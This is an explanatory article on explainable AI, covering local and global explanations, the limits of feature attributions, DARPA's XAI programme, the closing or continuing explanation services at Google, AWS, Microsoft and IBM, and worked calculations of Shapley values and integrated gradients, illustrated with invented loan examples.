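# Explainable AI services, and whether the behaviour of deployed AI systems can be predicted and explained

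## What it means to explain or predict an AI system

Explainable AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that aims to give people reasons for what an AI system does. It includes academic research, open-source software and commercial services. A typical service takes a customer's model and one input, and returns the model's output with a score for each part of the input. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a specification from two international standards bodies, defines explainability as a property of a system that lets "a given human audience" understand the reasons for its behaviour. Explainability under this definition depends on the audience, so a system can be explainable to its engineers but not to someone whose application it rejected.

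People want explanations partly to account for a past decision and partly to know what to expect next. A good account of the last decision often doesn't help predict the next one, and a small example shows why.

### One loan, three questions

In this invented example, a bank uses a model to score loan applications. All figures about the bank are also invented. A *model* here is a mathematical function whose settings a computer has adjusted to fit past data, in this case old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Each measurable property that goes into the function is a *feature*. The bank's model uses five features: income, debt as a share of income, missed payments in the past two years, years at the current address, and postcode. The model estimates the chance that the applicant will default, and the bank lends if that chance is below 20%.

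An applicant scores 26% and the bank refuses her. There are now three things somebody might want to know.

- Why did the model put her at 26%? This is the *why* question.
- What would the model have given her with no missed payments, or with a different postcode? This is the *what-if* question, and the answer to it is the model's *counterfactual behaviour*.
- How will the loan system behave between now and next summer: how many people will it refuse, which people, and how often wrongly? This is the *forecast* question.

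The why question and the what-if question require different evidence. The why question is about a single past calculation, and an engineer can in principle answer it by inspecting that calculation. Anyone who can run the model can answer the what-if question by changing the input and running it again, without needing an explanation. The applicant has to ask partly because she can't run the model.

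The answer to the forecast question depends on who applies. Suppose that in September the bank starts taking applications through a price-comparison website, and many younger people with short address histories apply. Refusals might rise from 12% of applicants to 19% even though the model had not changed, and studying one woman's 26% would not have revealed this. Such a difference between the inputs a bank tested its system on and those the system receives in use is called *distribution shift*.

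The word "behaviour" obscures the difference between these questions. In a March 2025 draft of the specification, ISO/IEC define it to include a particular decision, a relationship among several decisions, and a statistical property of all the system's decisions, including future ones. A vendor who promises to "explain the system's behaviour" could mean a reason for one refusal or a statement about next year's refusal rate, so a buyer should ask which of these the vendor is offering.

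### Kinds of explanation

A *local explanation* accounts for one output on one input, and a *global explanation* describes how a model behaves over a range of inputs. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the UK's science academy, associates local explanations with users, such as someone contesting a rejected loan application, and global ones with developers who want to know where a system will do well or badly.

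The most common local explanation is a *feature attribution*, which scores each feature by how much it contributed to one output, relative to a *baseline*. The baseline is the reference input, or set of inputs, that the applicant is compared with. If the bank uses all its past applicants, whose average score is 8%, there are 18 percentage points to account for, and an attribution might divide them like this: postcode +12, debt +5, missed payments +2, income −1. If it uses only the applicants it accepted, whose average is 5%, there are 21 points to divide and the feature scores would be different. Both baselines are valid, but the first compares her with everybody who applied and the second with those who got a loan. Several methods produce feature attributions, the best known of them based on the Shapley value from game theory.

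An attribution of this sort is an explanation *after the fact* (or post hoc), because someone analyses a finished model to find out what it did. The bank could instead use a model simple enough to read, such as a scorecard that gives two points for each missed payment and three for debts above 40% of income, and refuses anyone who reaches five. The scorecard itself explains the decision, and the applicant could check the result by hand. ISO/IEC call this intrinsic interpretability, but caution that access to a model is not enough, since a structure of millions of parameters is usually unintelligible even when every parameter is visible. According to the Royal Society, a system that is interpretable by design may be no less accurate for some applications.

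The bank can check two properties, whichever kind of explanation it chooses. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what produced the output. *Simulatability* is how well a person, or another model, can predict the system's outputs, with or without an explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) distinguishes two ways to test simulatability. In the first, people predict the output for a new input. In the second, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of that input.

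### Convincing, faithful and useful are different things

The bank's letter to the applicant is persuasive but unfaithful to the model. It gives missed payments as the reason for the refusal, which makes sense to her because she did miss two, and would make sense to any loan officer. But if an engineer deletes the missed payments from her file and runs the model again, her score falls only from 26% to 25%, and she is still refused. If the engineer instead changes her postcode to one across the river, her score falls to 13% and she gets the loan. These drops need not equal the attribution scores, which compare her with other applicants rather than with an edited version of her own file.

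Two terms from the ISO/IEC draft describe what went wrong. A *rationale* identifies causes that affected the decision, while a *justification* is information sufficient to choose that decision, with no assumption about what affected it. Under the draft's definition, an explanation can express either one. If two missed payments would be reason enough to refuse somebody, the bank's letter is a justification and therefore counts as an explanation.

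That seems too generous for a case like this, because what the letter leaves out may matter most. In its briefing, the Royal Society points out that a system used in criminal justice can exclude ethnicity and still take in postcodes that correlate with it. It also warns that plausible explanations could mislead users about how well a system works. Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor safeguard, because Hase and Bansal found that users' ratings of explanations did not predict how much those explanations helped them anticipate the model's behaviour.

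An explanation can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose the bank's model adds up the results of 800 small decision trees. A printout of every branch that the application followed would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict the next decision.

A shorter explanation may not make other decisions easier to predict. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant a loan and writes, "Your postcode raised your risk score." This is true of her, but the model counts postcode only for people who have lived at their address for less than two years. A neighbour who moved in ten years ago reads the letter, expects to be refused too, and gets a loan, because nothing in the letter showed which applicants the statement applied to. A loan officer who has seen 500 decisions may be able to guess the next one fairly well without any explanation, so an explanation helps with prediction only if it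 improves on those guesses.

### The model and the deployed system

The problems described so far arise inside the model, but a deployed system also includes everything that feeds the model, surrounds it or acts on its output. In the loan case, that includes the credit bureau's data, a rule that rejects some applications before scoring, the 20% cut-off, and the officer who can overrule the result.

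ISO/IEC touch on this in two notes to their definitions. The first is that the features that reach a model may differ from what the user typed in, because the input may pass through several layers of processing. The second is that a system's behaviour may come from its models or from how they interact. Suppose the bureau has confused our applicant with someone of the same name, and the missed payments are not hers. An attribution that assigns +2 to the missed payments describes the model correctly but doesn't help anyone find the mistake.

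The gap widens if the bank uses a language model to take customers' applications by conversation. The model receives a *prompt*, the bank's standing instructions placed before the customer's words, and can use *tools*, such as a function for looking up a credit record. Users phrase things in their own ways and learn from each other what to write. The supplier issues updates, and other systems, perhaps a fraud filter, act on the same application.

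An explanation of the model alone leaves out most of what affects a deployed system's behaviour. It can cover the prompt, which is part of the model's input, if whoever computes the explanation has the full text. It can also cover a tool's result, which is input too, but not why the bureau returned that record. It leaves out who uses the system and how they adapt, what the fraud filter does with the output, and next month's update, after which the explanation will describe a model the bank no longer runs.

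### Who needs an explanation

Different people come to the same system with different questions, and most of them have more than one.

| Who | What they ask about the loan system | Which question it is |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where does the model go wrong, and what in the data or design causes it? | Why, over many cases |
| Operator (the bank and its loan officers) | Can we rely on this score, and will that still be true next month? | Why, then forecast |
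| Affected person | Why me, and what would have to be different? | Why and what-if |
| Regulator | Does the bank treat applicants lawfully, and will it go on doing so? | Why across groups, and forecast |

An affected person may need only a simple explanation. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* gives the example of a credit score, where it might be enough to tell someone which factor, such as a late payment, lowered their score. The purpose of the explanation also matters. The Royal Society describes citizens' juries from 2018 whose members cared more about explanations when a person would need one to challenge a decision or change their own behaviour. In some other settings, they put accuracy first.

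The briefing also notes that people tend to ask contrastive questions, about why a system made one decision instead of another. So the refused applicant will probably read the bank's reason as advice. If the bank cites missed payments, she may pay every bill on time for six months, then apply again and be refused because her postcode still counts against her.

### What DARPA set out to do

In May 2017 DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched its explainable AI programme, the largest early attempt to combine explanation with prediction. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha report that the agency defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey "how they will behave in the future".

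The intended user was someone who depends on a system's recommendations or actions, such as an intelligence analyst sorting through flagged footage or an operator sending out an autonomous vehicle. DARPA wanted that user to be able to answer six questions: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. The refused applicant has no obvious place in this scheme because they don't use the system.

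Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha argue that measuring an explanation's effectiveness requires testing it on people. The planned experiments compared users who had full, partial or no explanations, and also included a conventional system that offered none. One measure was whether users could predict what the system would do. Google launched its commercial explanation service in 2019, while the programme was still running.

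The user studies had mixed results. Turek, DARPA's programme manager, reported in the July 2021 slides *Explainable AI (XAI)* that the studies had about 12,700 participants, some 1,900 of them supervised by researchers. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but they performed better only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to be useful, and the effort of interpreting one could hinder them. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which is encouraging because that is when users most need to notice a problem.

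Turek reports a study in which radiologists saw examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They could then predict the algorithm better than they could predict the condition. The slides include no comparison with radiologists who saw no examples, so it is hard to know how much the examples helped.

When the programme closed in 2021, its managers concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. They also concluded that the field still lacked well-established measures of whether an explanation works. They had hoped for a computational model of how people explain things to each other, but settled for a descriptive one.

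DARPA has since taken a different approach to prediction, with a programme called Artificial Intelligence Quantified that seeks mathematical guarantees about what a system can do. DARPA's announcement (2024) observed that slightly rewording a question can completely change a chatbot's answer, so a good test result may not hold even for the same question in different words. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a 2026 keynote on the programme, Shafto goes further, saying that evaluation is almost entirely empirical, with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He was arguing for new theory, which is a reason to discount his claim somewhat. Testing and monitoring can support estimates of future behaviour, and a bank may find these good enough to act on even though they fall well short of a guarantee.

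## Which explanation services exist and which are closing

Companies have fewer ready-made explanation services to choose from than at the start of 2026. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for its service in July 2026, and Google will shut its service down in March 2027. Microsoft and IBM still offer theirs. Each of the four services is part of a platform on which customers train and run models.

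The services mostly run published methods that anyone can use. The most common is SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for a model's outputs. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs around one input, and integrated gradients sums a model's gradients (its sensitivity to each feature) along a path from a baseline to the input. SHAP and LIME are available as free, open-source libraries, so a customer who loses the service can still run either method.

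| | Google: Vertex Explainable AI | Amazon: SageMaker Clarify | Microsoft: Responsible AI dashboard | IBM: watsonx.governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user submits | A registered model, a method, a baseline, and the inputs to explain | A model and a dataset, or single inputs to a live model | A registered model, training data and test data | Training data, or an archive made with IBM's notebook, plus settings |
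| Method | Shapley estimates, integrated gradients or XRAI (for images); search for similar examples | SHAP | SHAP, applied to a second model that imitates the first | SHAP or LIME |
| What comes back | The output with a score per feature, or a list of similar examples | Scores per input and overall, plots, bias metrics | Feature scores, error and fairness views, changes that would flip an output | Scores per input and overall, changes that would alter the outcome |
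| Models supported | Nearly all for scores; TensorFlow only for examples | Tabular, text and image | Tabular models built with scikit-learn | Tabular, text and image, with exceptions |
| Status | No new features since 16 March 2026; shuts on 16 March 2027 | Closed to new customers since 30 July 2026; existing customers continue | Open | On offer as of May 2026 |

### Google

Google launched its Explainable AI service on 21 November 2019. In *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI*, Frey (2019) suggested that companies could use the explanations to improve a model or share them with the people who use its results. Frey also noted that explanations reflect the patterns a model found in its data, and don't reveal fundamental relationships in the population the data came from.

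Andrew Moore, then Google's chief scientist for AI, was more cautious about the audience, describing the service in The Register's *Explain yourself, mister* as a diagnostic tool for "a knowledgeable data scientist." He said of explainability, "It's not a panacea." He credited the tools with exposing a flaw in a medical model before launch, but said Google asked every user to read a white paper on the dangers, such as mistaking correlation for causation. A loan applicant who receives an attribution in a letter will not have read the white paper.

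A customer who wants feature attributions registers a model with Google, chooses a method and a baseline, and requests explanations along with predictions. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* gives the example of a neural network that predicts how long a bike ride will take. An ordinary request returns the predicted number of minutes, and a request for an explanation also returns a score for each feature, measured against the median ride.

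The right method depends on the model. Google's sampled Shapley method estimates Shapley values from a sample of the possible orders of features. It works on any model, including collections of decision trees. Integrated gradients works only on models whose gradients can be calculated, usually neural networks, and takes less computation on them than sampled Shapley. XRAI is for photographs. It scores the pixels with integrated gradients, divides the picture into small regions, and ranks the regions by how densely the high scores fall in them, so the user sees a highlighted area instead of scattered dots.

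### Explanations by similar examples

Google's service can also provide *example-based explanations*, which show similar past cases instead of scores. Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a new list of numbers, called an embedding, and inputs that the network processes similarly tend to have similar embeddings in the later layers. The customer picks a layer, often the last one before the output. The service then returns the stored examples, typically from the training data, whose embeddings are closest to the new input's.

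In Google's example, a model confidently labels a photograph of a bird as a plane. If the nearest training examples are all dark silhouettes of planes, the developer probably needs more pictures of birds in silhouette. If they are mostly birds, the model had suitable data, which suggests that it is too simple. Attributions are less useful here because, as Google Cloud acknowledges, they don't always show whether a problem comes from the model or its data.

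Similar examples also help somewhat with prediction. If a medical model predicts flu and the most similar patients in the training data all had flu, a doctor can be more confident in the result than if half of them had colds. An input far from every training example is probably an outlier, and flagging it is useful because neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong.

These explanations assume that similar inputs get similar outputs, which Google says it generally expects. The assumption is weakest near a cut-off. If a bank's cut-off is 20%, two loan applicants with almost identical files might score 19.8% and 20.2%, and the bank would lend to only one of them. The choice of layer is another weak point. Google advises customers to try several layers and choose one using a measure such as how often the neighbours' classes match, or by checking whether the examples look sensible.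 Customers who choose by appearance will get sensible-looking examples even if those examples don't reflect how the model works.

The service also supports only TensorFlow models that can supply an embedding. It excludes decision trees and models built with PyTorch or XGBoost, two other common toolkits, so a bank whose model adds up 800 decision trees could not have used it.

### Google's list of what attributions cannot show

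Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* is a frank document, and most of it applies equally to the other providers' attributions. In terms of the refused loan applicant, it comes to this:

- The +12 for her postcode describes one prediction for one person. To learn roughly how the model treats everybody, the bank has to combine attributions over its whole dataset.
- A high score for postcode means the model uses postcode. It doesn't establish that living there has anything to do with repaying a loan.
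- Attributions alone can't tell the bank whether its model is fair, unbiased or of sound quality.
- The scores and their interpretation may change significantly if the bank switches to a different baseline.
- The scores are estimates. Increasing the number of calculation steps makes them more precise, and they "could change dramatically" as a result.

The last of these can mislead a customer. If the bank raises the precision setting and the score for debt falls from +5 to +2, the model has not changed, and the earlier score was a poor estimate.

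Google claims too much when it says an attribution shows that the model "is or is not using the feature". If the baseline is a single typical applicant and our applicant has exactly the same income, income will score zero for her, even if the model relies on it heavily for other people.

Among the image methods, XRAI does badly on panoramas and on low-contrast pictures such as X-rays. Integrated gradients works better on X-rays, but its default outlines are not ranked by importance and may run across several objects.

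Google Cloud deprecated the service on 16 March 2026, meaning that it stopped adding features. On 16 March 2027 it will withdraw the interfaces that customers' programs use to request explanations. It recommends using open-source libraries such as SHAP and LIME instead. Customers who have used the service since 2019 will have moved once already, because Google launched it on two older platforms, AutoML Tables and AI Platform Prediction, which it closed in July 2024 and April 2025 respectively. When it closed AI Platform Prediction, it deleted the models, their metadata and their deployments.

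### Amazon

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers explanations through SageMaker Clarify. According to AWS's *Model Explainability*, the service computes SHAP values for tabular, text and image models, in a batch job over a dataset or in real time for a live model. It also draws *partial dependence plots*, which show how a model's predictions tend to change as one feature varies.

According to AWS, people tend to ask why a decision had one outcome instead of another, and the baseline represents the outcome they expected. Customers typically use an average or uninformative example as the baseline, but two people may have expected different outcomes from the same decision and so need different baselines.

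AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it but will get no new features, and AWS has announced no end date for them. AWS's *Clarify availability change* explains how to replace each part of the service. Clarify ran the SHAP library internally, so customers can install SHAP and compute the attributions themselves. AWS supplies a notebook (a ready-made script with commentary) that does this for a deployed model. The bias metrics, which compare outcomes between groups of people, use published formulas, so customers can calculate them with ordinary data-analysis software.

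AWS also sells Bedrock Evaluations, which tests large language models for accuracy, robustness and toxicity. It replaces Clarify's tests of such models, but AWS states in the same guidance that it doesn't replace explainability or bias detection for predictive models. A bank that moved its loan model from Clarify to Bedrock Evaluations could not attribute a refusal to postcode or debt. Even for a language model, a test score measures how well the model did on a set of questions and doesn't explain any one answer.

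### Microsoft

The Responsible AI dashboard is part of Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's platform for building and running models. Microsoft made the dashboard generally available in November 2022. According to Microsoft's *Create the Responsible AI dashboard*, a customer produces a dashboard by registering a model with its training and test data, selecting components, and running them as a pipeline. The dashboard has interactive views of the model's errors, its performance for different groups, and the importance of its features, both overall and for individual cases.

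The feature scores come from a *surrogate*, a second model trained to imitate the customer's. Microsoft builds the surrogate with LightGBM, a program that combines decision trees, and applies a version of SHAP designed for trees. The surrogate can learn from any model's inputs and outputs without access to its internal workings.

The disadvantage is that the scores describe the surrogate rather than the bank's model. Suppose the bank's model gives our applicant a 26% risk and the surrogate gives her 18%, which is below the cut-off. The attribution will then explain an approval, although the bank refused her the loan. A surrogate that agrees with the original on 97% of decisions can still fail in this way for a particular person, and it is probably more likely to do so for someone unlike most of the training data. Before using such an explanation, the bank should compare the two models' outputs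 for that applicant.

Other components of the dashboard come closer to answering the applicant's what-if question. One searches for small changes to an input that would reverse the model's decision, and produces ten sets of changes per case by default. In Microsoft's example, Taylor would have got a loan with $10,000 more in annual income and two fewer credit cards. The customer can specify which features may vary and within what range. Without these limits, the search might return changes the applicant cannot make, such as being ten years older.

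A separate component uses historical data, not the model, to estimate the effect of a change in the world, such as what a medicine does to blood pressure. Microsoft's *Generate a Responsible AI insights with YAML and Python* tells customers who want only this analysis to submit a dummy model, because the software won't run without one. A bank could therefore find on the same dashboard that paying off a credit card would lower an applicant's score but make no difference to whether she repaid the loan. Both findings could be true, because the first is about the model and the second is about the applicant.

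The dashboard accepts only tabular models built with scikit-learn, an open-source toolkit, and displays at most 5,000 rows. Microsoft also documents methods for text and image models, but refers customers to an open-source toolbox for dashboards for those models.

As of March 2026, Microsoft's documentation of the dashboard's explanations carried no retirement notice. Berry (2026), in *Azure Machine Learning*, an independent analysis dated 5 October, describes a roadmap for the platform that runs into 2027. Because Berry is writing about the platform as a whole, this is good evidence that the platform will continue but weaker evidence that the dashboard will. He also lists the overlap among Microsoft's AI platforms as a risk for customers.

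Microsoft has retired some older explanation tools. In *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*, Smith (2025) asked on a Microsoft forum why the explanation charts for automatically built models had disappeared. A Microsoft moderator replied that the company had deprecated the feature on 15 March 2025, after 18 months' notice, and that users should move to the Responsible AI dashboard. This may not have helped, because Microsoft lists automatically built models in its standard format as unsupported by the dashboard.

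Microsoft ended support for the first version of the platform's command-line tools on 30 September 2025, and set 30 June 2026 as the end of support for the first version of its Python toolkit. Existing workflows that customers coded with these versions will keep running, but without support they could develop security problems or stop working if the platform changes.

### IBM

IBM includes explanations in watsonx.governance, a product for tracking an organisation's models and their risks. It incorporates Watson OpenScale, an older IBM monitoring product. According to IBM's *Configuring explainability*, the customer chooses SHAP or LIME to explain single decisions, and can also choose either one to explain the model overall. Both methods collect the model's outputs for many altered copies of an input, and the customer sets the number of copies. A customer who doesn't want to provide training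 data can instead run a notebook and upload the archive it produces.

IBM's service can also produce what is in effect a contrastive explanation. The customer marks certain features as *controllable*, and the service looks for changes to them that might alter the result, so the customer's choice of features strongly influences the explanation. In the loan example, a new postcode would get the applicant her loan, while clearing her missed payments would not. If the bank marks missed payments as controllable but not postcode, she won't learn from the explanation that a different postcode would have changed the decision. The bank may have a good reason to leave postcode out, since few people can move house to get a loan, but she should also be told that it counts.

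For the overall explanation, IBM reports a stability score between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the current importance of the features matches their importance in an earlier explanation. A high score means the explanation has changed little, but both versions could be wrong.

The service can't explain certain models from SPSS, IBM's statistics software, if they return only the probability of the winning class. SHAP explanations can also fail if the sample is large or a column name contains an equals sign.

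### The reasons for the closures

Neither Google nor Amazon has given a reason for withdrawing its service. Google states the dates and the alternatives, and AWS says it decided "after careful consideration". Clarify's withdrawal may be part of a wider cutback at AWS. LeMagIT's *Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2026) reports that on 30 June AWS announced it would close 20 services to new customers, nine of them connected with SageMaker. LeMagIT links one of these closures, that of a marketplace for paid online tasks, to the rise of generative AI, but AWS hasn't confirmed the link.

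The closures aren't evidence for or against the methods. Both companies are telling customers to keep using SHAP, and every limit on Google's list still applies to attributions that customers compute themselves.

### Moving to an open-source library

Clarify customers keep the most. They can run the same SHAP engine on the same model, and with the same baseline and settings the scores should be much the same as before. Their past results are in their own Amazon storage, and AWS suggests leaving them there or archiving any they may need for an audit.

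Google's customers face a bigger change. The SHAP library also estimates Shapley values, but it may use a different baseline or sampling method, and LIME calculates something else. Moving to either could therefore change a feature's score even though the model stays the same. In its notice, Google suggests no specific replacement for XRAI or example-based explanations. A team with some engineering skill can rebuild example-based explanations using a Google notebook that shows how to extract embeddings from a TensorFlow model and search them for neighbours.

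Every customer loses the infrastructure that runs the explanation method. With a managed service, one request can return both the prediction and its explanation. After the move, the customer has to write the code that calls the library, pay for the computing, store the results and control who sees them. The customer also has to make sure that library updates don't change the scores unnoticed. For example, the pattern in AWS's guidance for scheduled checks on bias and feature importance connects six AWS products.

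In return, the customer gets code that it can read, test and take to another provider. The customer also has to write down exactly which baseline it is using, which makes the baseline harder to overlook.

A bank that uses Google's service has about five months left to do two things that it can't do after the service closes. The first is to request any explanations it still needs for past decisions and save them with the input, model version, method, baseline and precision setting. An auditor can't interpret a score of +12 without knowing the baseline. The second is to explain the same few hundred applications with both the old service and the new library. If the results disagree, the bank should check the baselines first, then increase the number of samples and see whether the scores stabilise. Clarify's existing customers can make the same comparison without a deadline.

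The open-source libraries are probably the best place to start a new project. Microsoft's dashboard is worth considering for a scikit-learn model that already runs on Azure, mainly for its error analysis and its search for changes that would reverse a decision. IBM's product may suit an organisation that has to keep records on many models at once. Both run SHAP or similar methods, so a team with its own working attribution script can use either product without depending on it.

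A buyer who chooses a managed service should ask whether each feature is a finished product or a *preview*, a trial version that the provider can withdraw more easily. The explanation charts that Smith lost were a preview, and in November 2024 Microsoft still labelled the dashboard's PDF scorecard a preview, though it recommends attaching the scorecard to compliance reports. The buyer should also ask which model the scores describe, whether buyers can export the results with their settings, and how much notice the provider must give before closing the service (Google is giving its customers one year).

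## How to compute a feature attribution

A team that runs its own explanation library has to choose settings that a managed service may set by default. Several of these settings change the scores, so the team needs to understand the calculation to choose them well. For a model with two features, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

### The Shapley value

A second invented lender uses a model that returns a probability of approval from income and debt. An applicant gets 0.80, and the lender compares her with a baseline applicant who gets 0.30. The lender then runs the model on her income with the baseline applicant's debt, and on the baseline applicant's income with her debt.

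| Features taken from the applicant | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.30 |
| Income only | 0.50 |
| Debt only | 0.40 |
| Income and debt | 0.80 |

The attribution must divide a rise of 0.50 between income and debt. Changing income alone adds 0.20 and changing debt alone adds 0.10, which leaves 0.20 that appears only when both change together. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two possible orders of change. If income changes first, it adds 0.20 and debt then adds 0.30. If debt changes first, it adds 0.10 and income then adds 0.40. The averages are 0.30 for income and 0.20 for debt, which sum to 0.50. Each feature therefore receives the amount it adds alone plus half of the shared 0.20.

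For a model with n features, let v(S) be the output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the others are absent. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, joining an empty set has a weight of 1/3, joining either one of the other features has 1/6, and joining both has 1/3.

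Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, set out the theorem behind its popularity. Only one way of dividing the total has all four of these properties:

- The scores add up to the whole difference (completeness).
- Two features that make the same contribution to every set get the same score.
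- A feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, proves a similar result for any explanation that gives each feature a score and adds up the scores. These theorems take v as given, so they don't determine which v to use. Two teams can compute exact Shapley values for the same applicant and get different results because they chose different baselines or different ways of making a feature absent.

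### The baseline decides the answer

Suppose a model multiplies two features, so that f = x₁ × x₂, and the input is (3, 2). The output is 6. The Shapley values depend on the starting point:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Difference to divide | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Every row is correct. In the last row, x₁ is 3 in both the baseline and the input, so x₂ accounts for all of the difference.

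Real models show the same effect. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which an all-zero baseline and an average baseline could disagree, for the same model and input, about the sign of most features' scores. Sarpong and Commey argue that this is a fault only if the analyst doesn't state the baseline, or presents the scores as the only right ones. That seems correct, but it means the analyst has to choose the baseline to fit the question:

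- Why did the bank refuse her? Use all past applicants or only the accepted ones, depending on the comparison she wants.
- Why is her score worse than it was in March? Use her own file from March.
- What in this scan made the model report a lesion? Use an image with nothing in it.

For neural networks, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) recommends a baseline that has an output near zero and carries no signal. A near-zero output alone is not enough, because a very slightly altered picture of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", and attributions computed from that baseline could reflect the microscope. The paper uses a black image as the baseline for pictures and an all-zero vector for text.

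A baseline of all zeros is a poor choice for explaining a loan decision. Google Cloud sets every feature to zero if the customer doesn't specify a baseline. The bank would then be comparing each applicant with somebody who has no income, no debts and no time at their current address. Income would probably get a large score for almost everyone, because almost every applicant has some income.

Using a set of past applicants avoids this problem. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the scores then add up to the applicant's output minus the mean output over the set. This mean generally differs from the output for an average applicant. In the multiplication example, the inputs (0, 0) and (2, 2) have outputs of 0 and 4, which average 2, but the average input, (1, 1), has an output of 1. A set is usually the better choice for tabular data because the average applicant might have unrealistic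 values, such as 0.4 missed payments or a postcode halfway between two towns.

### Estimating Shapley values

The exact formula needs the model's output for every possible set of features, and n features make 2ⁿ sets. The bank's five features make 32 sets, so the outputs are easy to compute. AWS's *Feature Attributions that Use Shapley Values* gives 50 features as an example of an impractical number. Fifty features make about 1.1 quadrillion sets, so scoring one applicant against a single baseline would take nearly 36 years at a million predictions a second.

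*Sampled Shapley* estimates the average from a few random orders:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Run the model on the baseline input.
3. Switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, in that order, and run the model after each switch. Each change in the output is that feature's contribution.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average the contributions.

One order takes six runs for the bank's five features. Google's service lets customers choose from 1 to 50 orders, and Google Cloud suggests 25 if they are unsure.

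*Kernel SHAP* treats the problem as a regression. It represents each set of features as a row of ones and zeros (present or absent), runs the model on the corresponding mixture, and fits a linear formula, φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ, to the outputs. The fitted coefficients are the attributions. The method works because of how much each row counts in the fit. A set with k features present has the weight

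(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. With five features, a set of one or four has a weight of 0.20, while a set of two or three has about 0.07. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, so the formula must match the model exactly at the baseline and at the applicant's own file. This forces the scores to add up.

In the two-feature example, the formula must give 0.30 at the baseline and 0.80 for the applicant, so the scores for income and debt must add up to 0.50. Scores of 0.30 and 0.20 come closest to the two remaining outputs, missing each by 0.10. These are the same Shapley values calculated earlier. Lundberg and Lee proved that the two calculations always agree if the regression uses every set. In practice, the program uses a sample of sets. Lundberg and Lee's earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting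 model predictions* (2016), reports that regression gave much more accurate estimates than averaging over a small number of orders. The comparison used two decision trees, so the advantage may be smaller on other models.

Some models don't need sampling. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey give the number of steps as roughly the number of trees, times the leaves per tree, times the square of the depth. For 800 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, that is about 1.8 million steps, which is trivial for a computer. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If each missed payment adds 3 points of risk and the average applicant has missed 0.5 payments, the Shapley value of missed payments for somebody who has missed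 two is 3 × (2 − 0.5) = 4.5 points.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one feature changes slightly. The attribution that takes the least computation would use the gradient at the applicant's file, but this fails wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the output isn't 0.

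Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. In this example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance travelled, 2, gives x the full score of 1. For an input x and a baseline x′, the formula is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

where α is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. A program approximates the integral as follows:

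1. Choose a number of points along the line.
2. Calculate the gradient for every feature at each point.
3. Average each feature's gradients over the points.
4. Multiply each average by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value.

With enough points, the scores are complete, because adding up a function's slopes along a path recovers its total rise. This holds for any smooth path, but different paths can divide the total differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values.

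On the multiplication example, integrated gradients gives the same scores as the Shapley value for all three baselines, but the two methods can also disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, which rise from a baseline of 0 to values of 1 and 3. The output then rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second 0, because the first is always the smaller one along the straight line. The Shapley value gives each 0.5, because neither can raise the output unless the other has also risen. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

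### XRAI for image regions

XRAI applies integrated gradients to pixels and then ranks whole regions by the density of their scores. According to Google Cloud, XRAI scores the pixels against a black baseline and a white one, and it divides the image into regions without using the scores.

Using both baselines compensates for a flaw in the formula. With a black baseline, a black pixel, such as one in a tyre, has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and scores zero, however much the model relies on it. A white baseline does the same to white pixels, such as those in snow.

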